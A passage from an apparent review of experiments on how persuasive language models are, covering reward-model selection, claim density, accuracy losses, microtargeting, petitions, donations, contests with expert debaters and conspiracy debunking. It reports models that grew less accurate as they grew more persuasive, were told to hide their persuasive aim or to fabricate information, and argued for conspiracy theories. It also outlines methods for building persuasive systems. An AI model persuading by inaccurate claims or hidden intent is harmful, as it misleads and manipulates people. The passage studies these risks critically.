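For the smallest model, which used 7.2 × 10²¹ operations, the line predicts an effect of 2.0 points, and the measured effect was 1.2. For the largest, which used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the line predicts 8.8, and the measured effect was 8.7. Because the predicted effect rises with the logarithm of computation, each further gain of 1.83 points requires ten times as much computation as the one before.

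Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, larger models weren't reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), although both are thought to be considerably larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (8.6). Since the two versions are thought to be the same size, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues attribute the 3.2-point gap to post-training. The gap is larger than the gain their trend line predicts from a tenfold increase in scale. But outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions, so they can't tell which kind of training made the difference, or whether anyone at the company was aiming for persuasion.

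### Imitating success and selecting for it

The second experiment tested two ways of training models to persuade. One was supervised fine-tuning, the method Jose and colleagues used to steer Llama away from propaganda. Here, the researchers trained open models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this made almost no difference to how persuasive the models were.

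One possible reason is that a conversation can succeed because the persuadee was easy to convince. A model that imitates the conversation learns everything the persuader wrote, including the parts that had no effect. If imitating measured successes adds so little, imitating famous speeches seems even less likely to make a model persuasive, since nobody ever measured the effect of most of them.

The other method used a reward model, which works as follows:

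1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, along with each persuadee's ratings.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be. This copy is the reward model.
3. In each new conversation, the persuader model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the persuadee saw only the one with the highest score.

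The reward model changes which reply the persuadee sees, but leaves the persuader's own parameters alone. How much it can help depends on how much the candidates differ. If their true effects follow a bell curve, the best-scoring of 12 replies will on average beat a random one by

gain = 1.63 × r × s,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the replies' effects and *r* is the correlation between the scores and the true effects. With *s* at 1 point and *r* at 0.5, the gain is about 0.8 points. Choosing from 20 candidates raises the multiplier only from 1.63 to 1.87, but if the candidates vary half as much, the gain halves. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that this is why commercial models benefited less, since their post-training may make their replies more alike.

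They also think their results understate what reward models can do, because all the candidate replies at a given turn followed the same instruction. The reward model could never choose, say, a factual reply over a story. Even so, it made Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They warn that people with little computing power could therefore build highly persuasive systems.

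That warning needs some qualification, because the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on tens of thousands of conversations with measured outcomes. Such data are expensive to collect and could be dangerous to publish. In their later study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most transcripts under a policy of the UK government's AI Security Institute, partly because others could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train persuasive models.

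Developers can also use reinforcement learning, which changes the persuader's parameters so that it produces high-scoring replies. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applied it to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The trained model became significantly more persuasive, though still less so than leading models. But its audience was another Llama model, so the gain may not carry over to people. Developers can also reward more than persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a system whose reward combined persuasion with emotion, politeness, coherence and avoiding repetition.

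### Facts against stories

The comparison of eight prompts comes closest to directly testing oratory against facts. The prompt each model received was assigned at random. The table shows each prompt's average effect relative to the basic prompt across all the experiments, and the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment.

| Prompt | What it told the model to do | Effect relative to basic prompt (points) | Claims |
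|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Combined | Use any of the other strategies, or none | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use rhetorical elements from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | – | 4.3 |
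| Moral reframing | Appeal to the persuadee's own moral values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the persuadee's views before arguing | −1.5 | 2.4 |

Suppose a voter opposes the flood barrier because of its cost. Under the storytelling prompt, the chatbot might describe a family that lost its home. Under the moral reframing prompt, it might argue that a thrifty town protects what it has already paid for. Under the information prompt, it would give her repair bills, insurance premiums and the record of barriers elsewhere. On average, the information prompt would likely move voters like her most.

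Stories and moral appeals still moved persuadees several points further than the control group moved. Storytelling did no better than the basic prompt, which left the model to choose its own approach. Its results ranged from 0.8 points below the basic prompt in the third experiment to 0.75 above it in one part of the first, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Deep canvassing, which human campaigners developed for doorstep conversations, did worst, falling 3.5 points below the basic prompt in the third experiment.

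The debate prompt is the closest to traditional public speaking, and it did comparatively well. On the ten widely polled issues in the first experiment, it even outperformed the information prompt, by 2.0 points to 1.4. But it also led models to make about three times as many factual claims as the basic prompt did, so the facts, the rhetoric or both may explain its success.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues caution that stories and careful listening may be less effective when they come from an AI. People may feel that a chatbot can't sympathise with them, and it has no experiences of its own to describe. The conversations were also in writing, without voice, gestures or the crowd that seemed to matter in the charisma experiments. The results are good evidence about how to prompt a chatbot for a private conversation, but much weaker evidence about how a person should speak at a rally.

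### Whether the number of claims is the reason

The researchers propose that models persuade mainly through claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims they make in a conversation. To test this, they used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the models' messages. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (0.87).

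Of the eight prompts, those that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, but with so few prompts the true value could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with an average of 0.30 more points of persuasion. In a broader analysis of every combination of model, training, prompt and personal details, differences in claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects. Persuadees' reports of how informative the conversation was followed the same pattern.

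The predictions below can be used to check how well the account fits particular results. Each prediction is 0.30 points per claim multiplied by the number of extra claims that a change produced.

| Change | Extra claims | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information instead of basic prompt, third experiment | 17.5 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Norms instead of basic prompt, third experiment | 7.6 | 2.3 | −0.9 |
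| Reward model, open models | 1.15 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models, third experiment | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The number of claims overpredicts persuasion in some cases and underpredicts it in others. The first result could mean that extra claims matter less once a conversation already has many. The norms prompt produced plenty of claims but reduced persuasion, perhaps because facts about what other people think are less convincing than facts about the issue. The reward model raised persuasion far more than its few extra claims would predict, so it must have also selected for something else, such as relevance or clarity.

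The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, so they can be confident that the information prompt made the model more persuasive, but not that the extra claims did. A model prompted to be informative may also write longer replies, answer objections more directly or sound more certain, and any of these could be what persuades people. A stricter experiment would add or remove claims while keeping length, tone and argument the same. When Hackenburg and colleagues later forced an AI to write short, slow replies, it made fewer claims and was less persuasive, but it also wrote far fewer words.

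If the number of claims does matter, each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that people may take the number of arguments itself as a sign that the case is strong, and say their data can't separate these possibilities. The difference matters for whether the influence is manipulative, since a persuader could impress people with the number of claims even if the claims were weak or false.

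### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated every claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But in the third experiment, the prompt that persuaded best also lowered accuracy, as these results show.

| Model | Claims, other prompts | Accurate | Claims, information prompt | Accurate |
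|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 | 90% | 10.9 | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 82% | 22.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 | 78% | 27.8 | 62% |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 73% | 35.3 | 45% |

The information prompt raised both the number of claims and the percentage that were inaccurate, so the number of inaccurate claims grew faster than the percentage. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, multiplying the averages gives roughly two inaccurate claims per conversation under other prompts and ten or eleven under the information prompt. The number of accurate claims also rose, from about 7 to about 17, but the persuadee had no easy way to tell them from the inaccurate ones.

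The pattern for training was similar but smaller. In open models, using the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training them to imitate successful conversations increased it by 4.9 points but did not make them more persuasive. Larger open models were generally more accurate, so greater persuasiveness does not always reduce accuracy.

False claims could have caused the extra persuasion, because an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one. Or they could be a by-product of a model running out of accurate facts to supply. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. They told one large open model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. However, the instruction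 to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether more extensive fabrication would increase persuasion.

The accuracy ratings correlated well with those of the two human fact-checkers (0.84), but that check used only messages from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was among the most accurate persuaders. Nobody checked by hand whether the ratings were equally reliable for Grok-3's much longer lists of claims.

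Someone who wanted to maximise persuasion would combine the most persuasive model, training and prompt. To estimate the effect of doing this, the researchers used a statistical model to predict which combinations would work best, then measured the actual effect of the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. People who had initially disagreed moved by 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The 500 conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation.

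### Tailoring arguments to the individual

Much of the public fear about AI persuasion concerns microtargeting, in which a campaign uses personal data to choose the message most likely to sway each person. The idea became notorious through claims about the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica's role in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American presidential election. Language models made the fear more plausible because they can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost.

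Early research on AI microtargeting gave conflicting answers. Some researchers concluded that it was powerful and therefore dangerous. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts examined political microtargeting with language models in a paper first released in 2023. Both later worked on the *Science* study, in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues list that paper among those that found limited, context-dependent or no evidence that microtargeting gives an advantage. The *Science* study had a much larger sample, so it could detect effects that smaller experiments would have missed.

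The researchers tested three ways to personalize the model's persuasion. The simplest added the persuadee's initial rating, and her written explanation of it, to the model's prompt. The others trained the model or the reward model on conversations accompanied by this information and nine further details, including age, education, party and trust in AI. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, with a margin of error of about 0.2, and no method added as much as one point in any experiment. Telling the model to supply information added about five times as much as the average for personalization.

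This is probably because people respond to the same argument in similar ways. If evidence that the barrier would save money moves young and old voters about equally, a campaign gains little from knowing a voter's age. Coppock and colleagues found that political advertisements had similar effects on different kinds of viewers, which supports this explanation.

The comparison may still understate how much tailoring matters. A chatbot given no information about a voter can also tailor its arguments to her replies, for example by discussing council tax if she says she is worried about it. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of giving the model information at the start, beyond what it learns during the conversation. The experiments also used only a short questionnaire, so they can't show how much a fuller personal history would help.

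### A conversation compared with a single message

In two of the experiments, some people read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI instead of talking to it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. Part of the difference may come from the extra time and material, since a nine-minute conversation can include many more arguments than 200 words. A fairer test of conversation itself would compare it with a much longer text.

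The advantage of conversation over a written message also seems to fade. In a follow-up a month after the first experiment, the effect of a GPT-4o conversation had dropped from 8.8 points to 3.2, and that of the written message from 6.1 to 3.0. The follow-up estimates are less precise than the immediate ones, but the evidence that the gap shrank is reasonably strong (p = 0.02).

### Changing minds and getting signatures

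These results all concern what people say they believe. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same methods make people act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

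Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation an average of 8p more from bonuses of between 50p and £4. But the conditions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, neither significantly different from zero.

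Information again did well at changing attitudes. In the first experiment, prompts to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but the effects on signing were almost the same. In the second, the information prompt produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies, 16.2 per hundred people. These strategies did best:

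- A combined prompt, which let the model choose among all the others, produced 23.7 extra signatures per hundred.
- Planning prompts, which had people decide when, where and how they would act, produced 21.2.
- Commitment prompts, which led people from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge, produced 20.6.

Planning and step-by-step commitments are more typical of sales than of oratory. The strategy closest to Aristotle's pathos was prompting the model to arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images and accounts of injustice. It produced fewer signatures than the commitment prompt but more than the information prompt, so it beat plain facts by at most 4.4 signatures per hundred.

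Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that attitudes and behaviour probably change through different mechanisms. Their evidence supports this, but not conclusively. With only eight strategies, the measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Information still produced 16 extra signatures per hundred people, a large effect by the standards of most petition experiments.

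The stronger evidence is that attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Facts may help to win over someone undecided about electoral reform, while a supporter who has never got round to signing needs a reason to do it now. This distinction would also fit Lazarsfeld's findings from 1940 and the envelope experiment in Birmingham.

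The researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and explained this to participants only afterwards, so Susser and colleagues would probably call the influence manipulative. Signing required only a minute and an email address, so the results don't show whether an AI could persuade people to do something harder, such as getting vaccinated.

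## AI compared with human persuaders

Until recently, direct comparisons between language models and people found neither clearly more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers experiments up to May 2025. Seven papers met its criteria, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than the humans. If ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point, with a margin of error of a little under two points either way.

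This average combines results from very different experiments. About three quarters of the variation between the 12 results seems to reflect real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Some used GPT-3, and others used Claude models several years newer. In seven comparisons people read a single message, and in five they exchanged messages with the persuader. One experiment counted how often people taking a quiz followed the persuader's advice, while another only asked readers how effective a vaccination message seemed. An average near zero could therefore mean that models are more persuasive than humans in some settings and less persuasive in others.

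Hölbling and colleagues examined why studies comparing AI with human persuaders get different results. The type of model, the format and the subject each explained little alone, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In the combined analysis, models did about half a standard deviation better against humans in conversation than with a single message. However, the analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results, so it could easily have fitted chance patterns in the data. It also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The researchers advise considerable caution.

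### Debaters, consultants and campaign videos

Most of the humans in early experiments were ordinary online workers. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) instead tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score. If that percentage counts individual verdicts, the model won 256 of 500, which is too close to half to show that either side was better.

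The model scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality. Raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they thought had won. This doesn't prove that the winning arguments persuaded them, because raters who had come to agree with a side might have judged it the winner for that reason.

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, measured opinions directly. They asked eight American political consultants to write messages of under 200 words on three divisive issues, and had GPT-4 write messages of the same average length. In some conditions GPT-4 also had to adopt the language and beliefs of a Democrat or a Republican. A total of 4,955 Americans each read three messages or none. The table shows GPT-4's lead over the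 consultants in points on a 0–100 scale, with negative numbers where the consultants did better.

| Position argued | GPT-4 without a role | GPT-4 playing a member of the reader's party |
|---|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| US elections are not rigged | 0.9 | −1.6 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.1 | −1.1 |
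| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.5 | 1.2 |

GPT-4 did better only on the right-leaning positions in the top three rows. None of the differences in the bottom three rows is statistically significant. All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. Their right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones, which suggests they didn't neglect the right-leaning ones. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that consultants normally write slogans or full-length speeches, often in teams over weeks, and may not be used to messages of this length.

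Playing a partisan did not make GPT-4 significantly more persuasive overall. Readers correctly identified the party it was playing only 46% of the time, so the imitation may not have been convincing enough for them to feel they were hearing from their own side.

Newer models have also beaten campaign videos. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 in August 2025. Some Americans watched a person argue for 30 to 60 seconds that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, while others chatted with one of the models about the issue. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by 20.3 points on average. Claude had the largest effect (22.4 points) and Grok the smallest (18.8). The researchers planned the same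 comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so they used an estimate from an earlier experiment instead. This makes the immigration result the stronger evidence.

Even that result compares two formats, a chat and a short video, as well as a machine and a person. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, several times as many as anyone can say in a minute. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the same AI models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. If the format made as much difference here, single messages from Chen and colleagues' models would have won over 13 or 14 people in a hundred, about the same as the video. This calculation is rough because the two studies had different issues and outcomes, but it shows that the format could account for the whole gap.

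### Recruiting people who could win

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* avoids this problem because people and AI had the same task. Hackenburg and colleagues ran its four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. In three of them, persuadees discussed one of ten British policy positions in a text chat of up to ten rounds. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, given the information prompt that had worked best in the *Science* study.

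The human persuaders came from four groups:

- Random laypeople were online workers chosen to be representative of the UK. The best tenth of them earned a £10 bonus.
- Tournament winners came from a contest in which 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. After four elimination rounds, about the top tenth qualified.
- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions, and they had competed for an average of nearly nine years.
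- Professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm. Their median experience was about 10,000 conversations.

All except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, which averaged more than £8 and rose with their effectiveness relative to the AI. In the table, the effect is the change compared with a neutral chat. The effect and AI's lead are both in points on the 0–100 scale.

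| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

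The margin of error for each lead is about 1.5 points, so AI clearly beat all four groups. AI also won over 48% of the people who started out opposed, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

Skill made a difference among humans, since the tournament winners shifted people's views about one and a half times as much as random laypeople did. Further experience seems to have added little. Canvassers who had held thousands of doorstep conversations did about as well as the tournament winners, and debaters with years of competition did only about a point better.

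A group's average could hide a few exceptional individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately. In the first two experiments, no one's estimate matched AI's average of 13.9 points, and the highest was 9.9. Each debater had only about 18 conversations, so the statistical model pulled individual estimates towards the group's average to reduce the influence of luck. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance. The researchers also calculated that a new recruit to any of the groups in these experiments would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating AI. This calculation assumes that persuasive ability follows a bell curve. If a few people are far more persuasive than that curve predicts, a study of about 300 persuaders could easily have missed them.

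### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The debaters might have lost because they had never studied their opponent. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues invited them back for the second experiment, and 43 returned. In two four-hour sessions, they used a coaching tool to chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The tool also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

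After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their effect rose by one point to 9.7, the highest of any human group, but the increase could be due to chance. AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it uses AI's results from the debaters' own experiment, while the table uses AI's average over three experiments.

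The second experiment also included an AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over it, while the AI had averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers made the constrained AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and told it to aim for short messages. Because models don't reliably keep to a word limit, the researchers reset the target every day with this formula:

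next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 57 by the halfway point, the next target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. The actual average was 55 words.

The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary one and tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). Fewer rounds of conversation can't explain the drop, because people stayed for just over six rounds with both versions of the AI. But the constraint changed both the length and speed of the AI's messages, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The tie is still a strong result for AI, because the constrained version lacked its main advantage and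 the debaters were some of the best in the world and had a day of coaching.

### Whether facts explain the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues think the ordinary AI was more persuasive because it could supply more information. It made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, while the constrained AI made about 12. People rated the constrained AI's arguments, and how much they had learned from it, about 12 points lower. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was were only six or seven points lower, and they found it more like a human. If the constraint had mainly made the AI seem colder, the ratings for understanding and enjoyment should have fallen most.

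The number of claims also predicted persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, accounting for 89% of the variation in their effects. It predicted persuasion about as well among the humans alone. After adjustment for the number of claims, the unconstrained AI had no significant advantage over people.

Persuasion rises roughly logarithmically with the number of claims, so each doubling adds a similar amount. Coaching raised the debaters' number of claims by 54%, or 1.6 claims, so they must have made about three per conversation beforehand. Going from three claims to the AI's 37 takes about 3.6 doublings, and the AI's lead was 6.0 points, or about 1.7 points per doubling. At that rate, the extra claims after coaching should have added about one point, which is what the experiment found.

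The number of claims does not fully explain the constrained AI's results. By the same arithmetic, it should have lost 2.7 points when its claims were reduced from 37 to 12, but it lost 4.2. It still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, so it should have beaten them by about two points instead of tying. The debaters may have chosen better arguments, or the wait for each reply may have annoyed the people the AI was trying to persuade.

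Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt as the *Science* study, but it gave no overall advantage. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 people in a hundred to 13 and made little difference to the other three models. Asking a model for facts therefore doesn't always make it more persuasive. The study didn't randomly vary the number of claims, though, so its result doesn't refute the explanation that the number of claims matters.

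In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those led by facts, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 points, which suggests that the humans did not lose because they tried to compete on facts. This is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison of prompts in the *Science* study, because people chose their own approach and described it themselves. People who are good at telling stories may have been more likely to tell them, which would have made stories look more effective than they are for most people.

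Confident language doesn't explain AI's lead either. An earlier experiment suggested that AI persuades partly through maximisers, words such as "absolutely" and "completely". In the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, AI used fewer maximisers and other emphatic words than the humans did. It also used fewer hedges, such as "perhaps", but adjusting for all these kinds of words did not reduce its lead.

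### Raising money

If AI persuades mainly by informing people, its lead over human persuaders might disappear when the aim is to get people to act. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, the strategies that made people feel they had learned more also changed their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but did not produce more signatures.

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared human canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6 at raising money for Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude, each persuadee could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told Claude to explain what an individual donation achieves, an approach that had produced many signatures in the petition experiments.

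Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more of their bonus, or about 7p, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 points more. Claude persuaded six more people in every hundred to give something than the canvassers did, and those who gave also gave more. The paper's abstract describes AI as more than three times as effective, but the canvassers' true effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 points, so that ratio is much less certain than the 14.7-point gap between Claude and the canvassers.

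People rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about. The largest difference was in helping people plan when and how to give, although Claude's instructions were mostly about what donations achieve. As the researchers acknowledge, people who felt convinced may have given high ratings for everything, so the ratings can't show what made them donate.

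### Typing, speaking and presence

All these contests took place in writing, but the humans had built their reputations by speaking. Debaters compete aloud, and canvassers usually meet donors in person. Writing could have put them at a disadvantage by removing their voice and presence and by slowing them down.

Losing voice and presence may not have made the human persuaders much less persuasive. Wittenberg and colleagues found that political videos were only slightly better than transcripts at changing attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But neither experiment compared a gifted speaker with an AI.

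The slow pace of typing probably mattered more. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so in the 95 seconds that a debater took to produce 54 written words, she could have said about 240, not far short of the AI's 294. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept AI-generated text out of the human conversations, but a campaign worker could normally paste in prepared answers. A talking AI would lose much of its speed advantage, because listeners can't take in speech as fast as they can read. If the volume of information explains AI's lead in text, that lead should shrink in spoken conversation.

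The limited evidence on voice is consistent with this. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, quoted in Willison (2024), reports a test involving more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races. Audio clips of the model had 78% of the effect of human clips on people's opinions, and spoken conversations with it had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human. Voice systems have improved since that 2024 model, so a current one might do better.

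Hackenburg and colleagues list other limits. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the persuaders they tested. Those persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, whereas a friend or a family doctor starts with trust that an AI may not have. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small decision compared with changing one's vote. All the effects were much smaller when the researchers contacted people again months later.

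### A crowd instead of a conversation

Beating debaters one to one is weak evidence of how well an AI would do as an orator. In a private chat, it can answer each person's objections, but a speech has to use the same words for everyone. Competitive debaters also may not be the best representatives of oratory. They train to convince judges, and Hackenburg and colleagues recruited them partly because they are good at producing a lot of evidence quickly. The contest therefore tested them on an ability in which a language model is especially strong.

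No published experiment seems to have had someone deliver a speech by a language model to a live audience and measured how far it changed their beliefs. Several projects come close, but they measured either the quality of arguments and speeches or the effect of a debate rather than a single speech. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, 2025) describes software that produces debate speeches with audio and a talking head. Human debate coaches preferred its arguments and evidence. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), judges rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) found that debates with language models often swayed both participants and audiences.

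The closest test in front of a live audience used an older kind of AI, IBM's Project Debater. In February 2019, it argued aloud against the champion debater Harish Natarajan about whether to subsidise preschools, before about 800 people (Scientific American, *An IBM AI Debates Humans*). Support for Natarajan's side rose from 13% to 30%, and he won the vote. But almost 60% of the audience said the machine had added to their knowledge of the subject, compared with 20% for Natarajan, according to Synced (2019). The speaker who informed people more persuaded them less, the opposite of the pattern in the text conversations. This was only one debate, though, and Natarajan may have had the better arguments or the easier side.

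Other listeners can also change how persuasive a message is. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people took part in a persuasive conversation alongside a second AI that played a fellow listener. They changed their attitudes more when it accepted the argument first, especially if they had chatted with it beforehand. When it disagreed, they changed less than people who had no companion. The reactions of a real crowd could therefore strengthen or weaken a speaker's effect.

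## False claims, and what protects an audience

Truth may have an advantage in an argument, because a true claim usually has more evidence behind it and an audience might notice when a persuader makes things up. But language models seem to persuade largely by supplying many factual claims, and a model can produce false ones as quickly as true ones. Conspiracy theories make a useful test, because most are false and researchers can have the same model argue for or against them.

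### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists think that conspiracy theories meet a psychological need and that believers therefore resist counterevidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that earlier counterevidence had been too weak and too general. In their experiments, believers described a theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo replied to that evidence with facts. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

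The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The 20% is a relative figure, so someone who started at 80 out of 100 would end at about 64. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

Some of the paper's numbers have needed correction. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarises the expression of concern that *Science*, which published the paper, later issued. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Their September 2026 update to the archive *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* gives results for 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction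 in belief is still about 20%. Stronger support than this reanalysis comes from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

The effect doesn't seem to depend on one particular kind of conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Just the facts* (2025) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and most of the versions worked. Researchers also tried the method on conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk, soon after each event, when few rebuttals existed. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the chatbot could counter these theories too, in experiments with 1,514 Americans who believed them.

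### The same method in reverse

These experiments show that AI can argue people out of false beliefs, but they don't show that having the truth on its side made this easier. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether it does in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100, which left room for belief to move either way, and randomly assigned each of them to a model that argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

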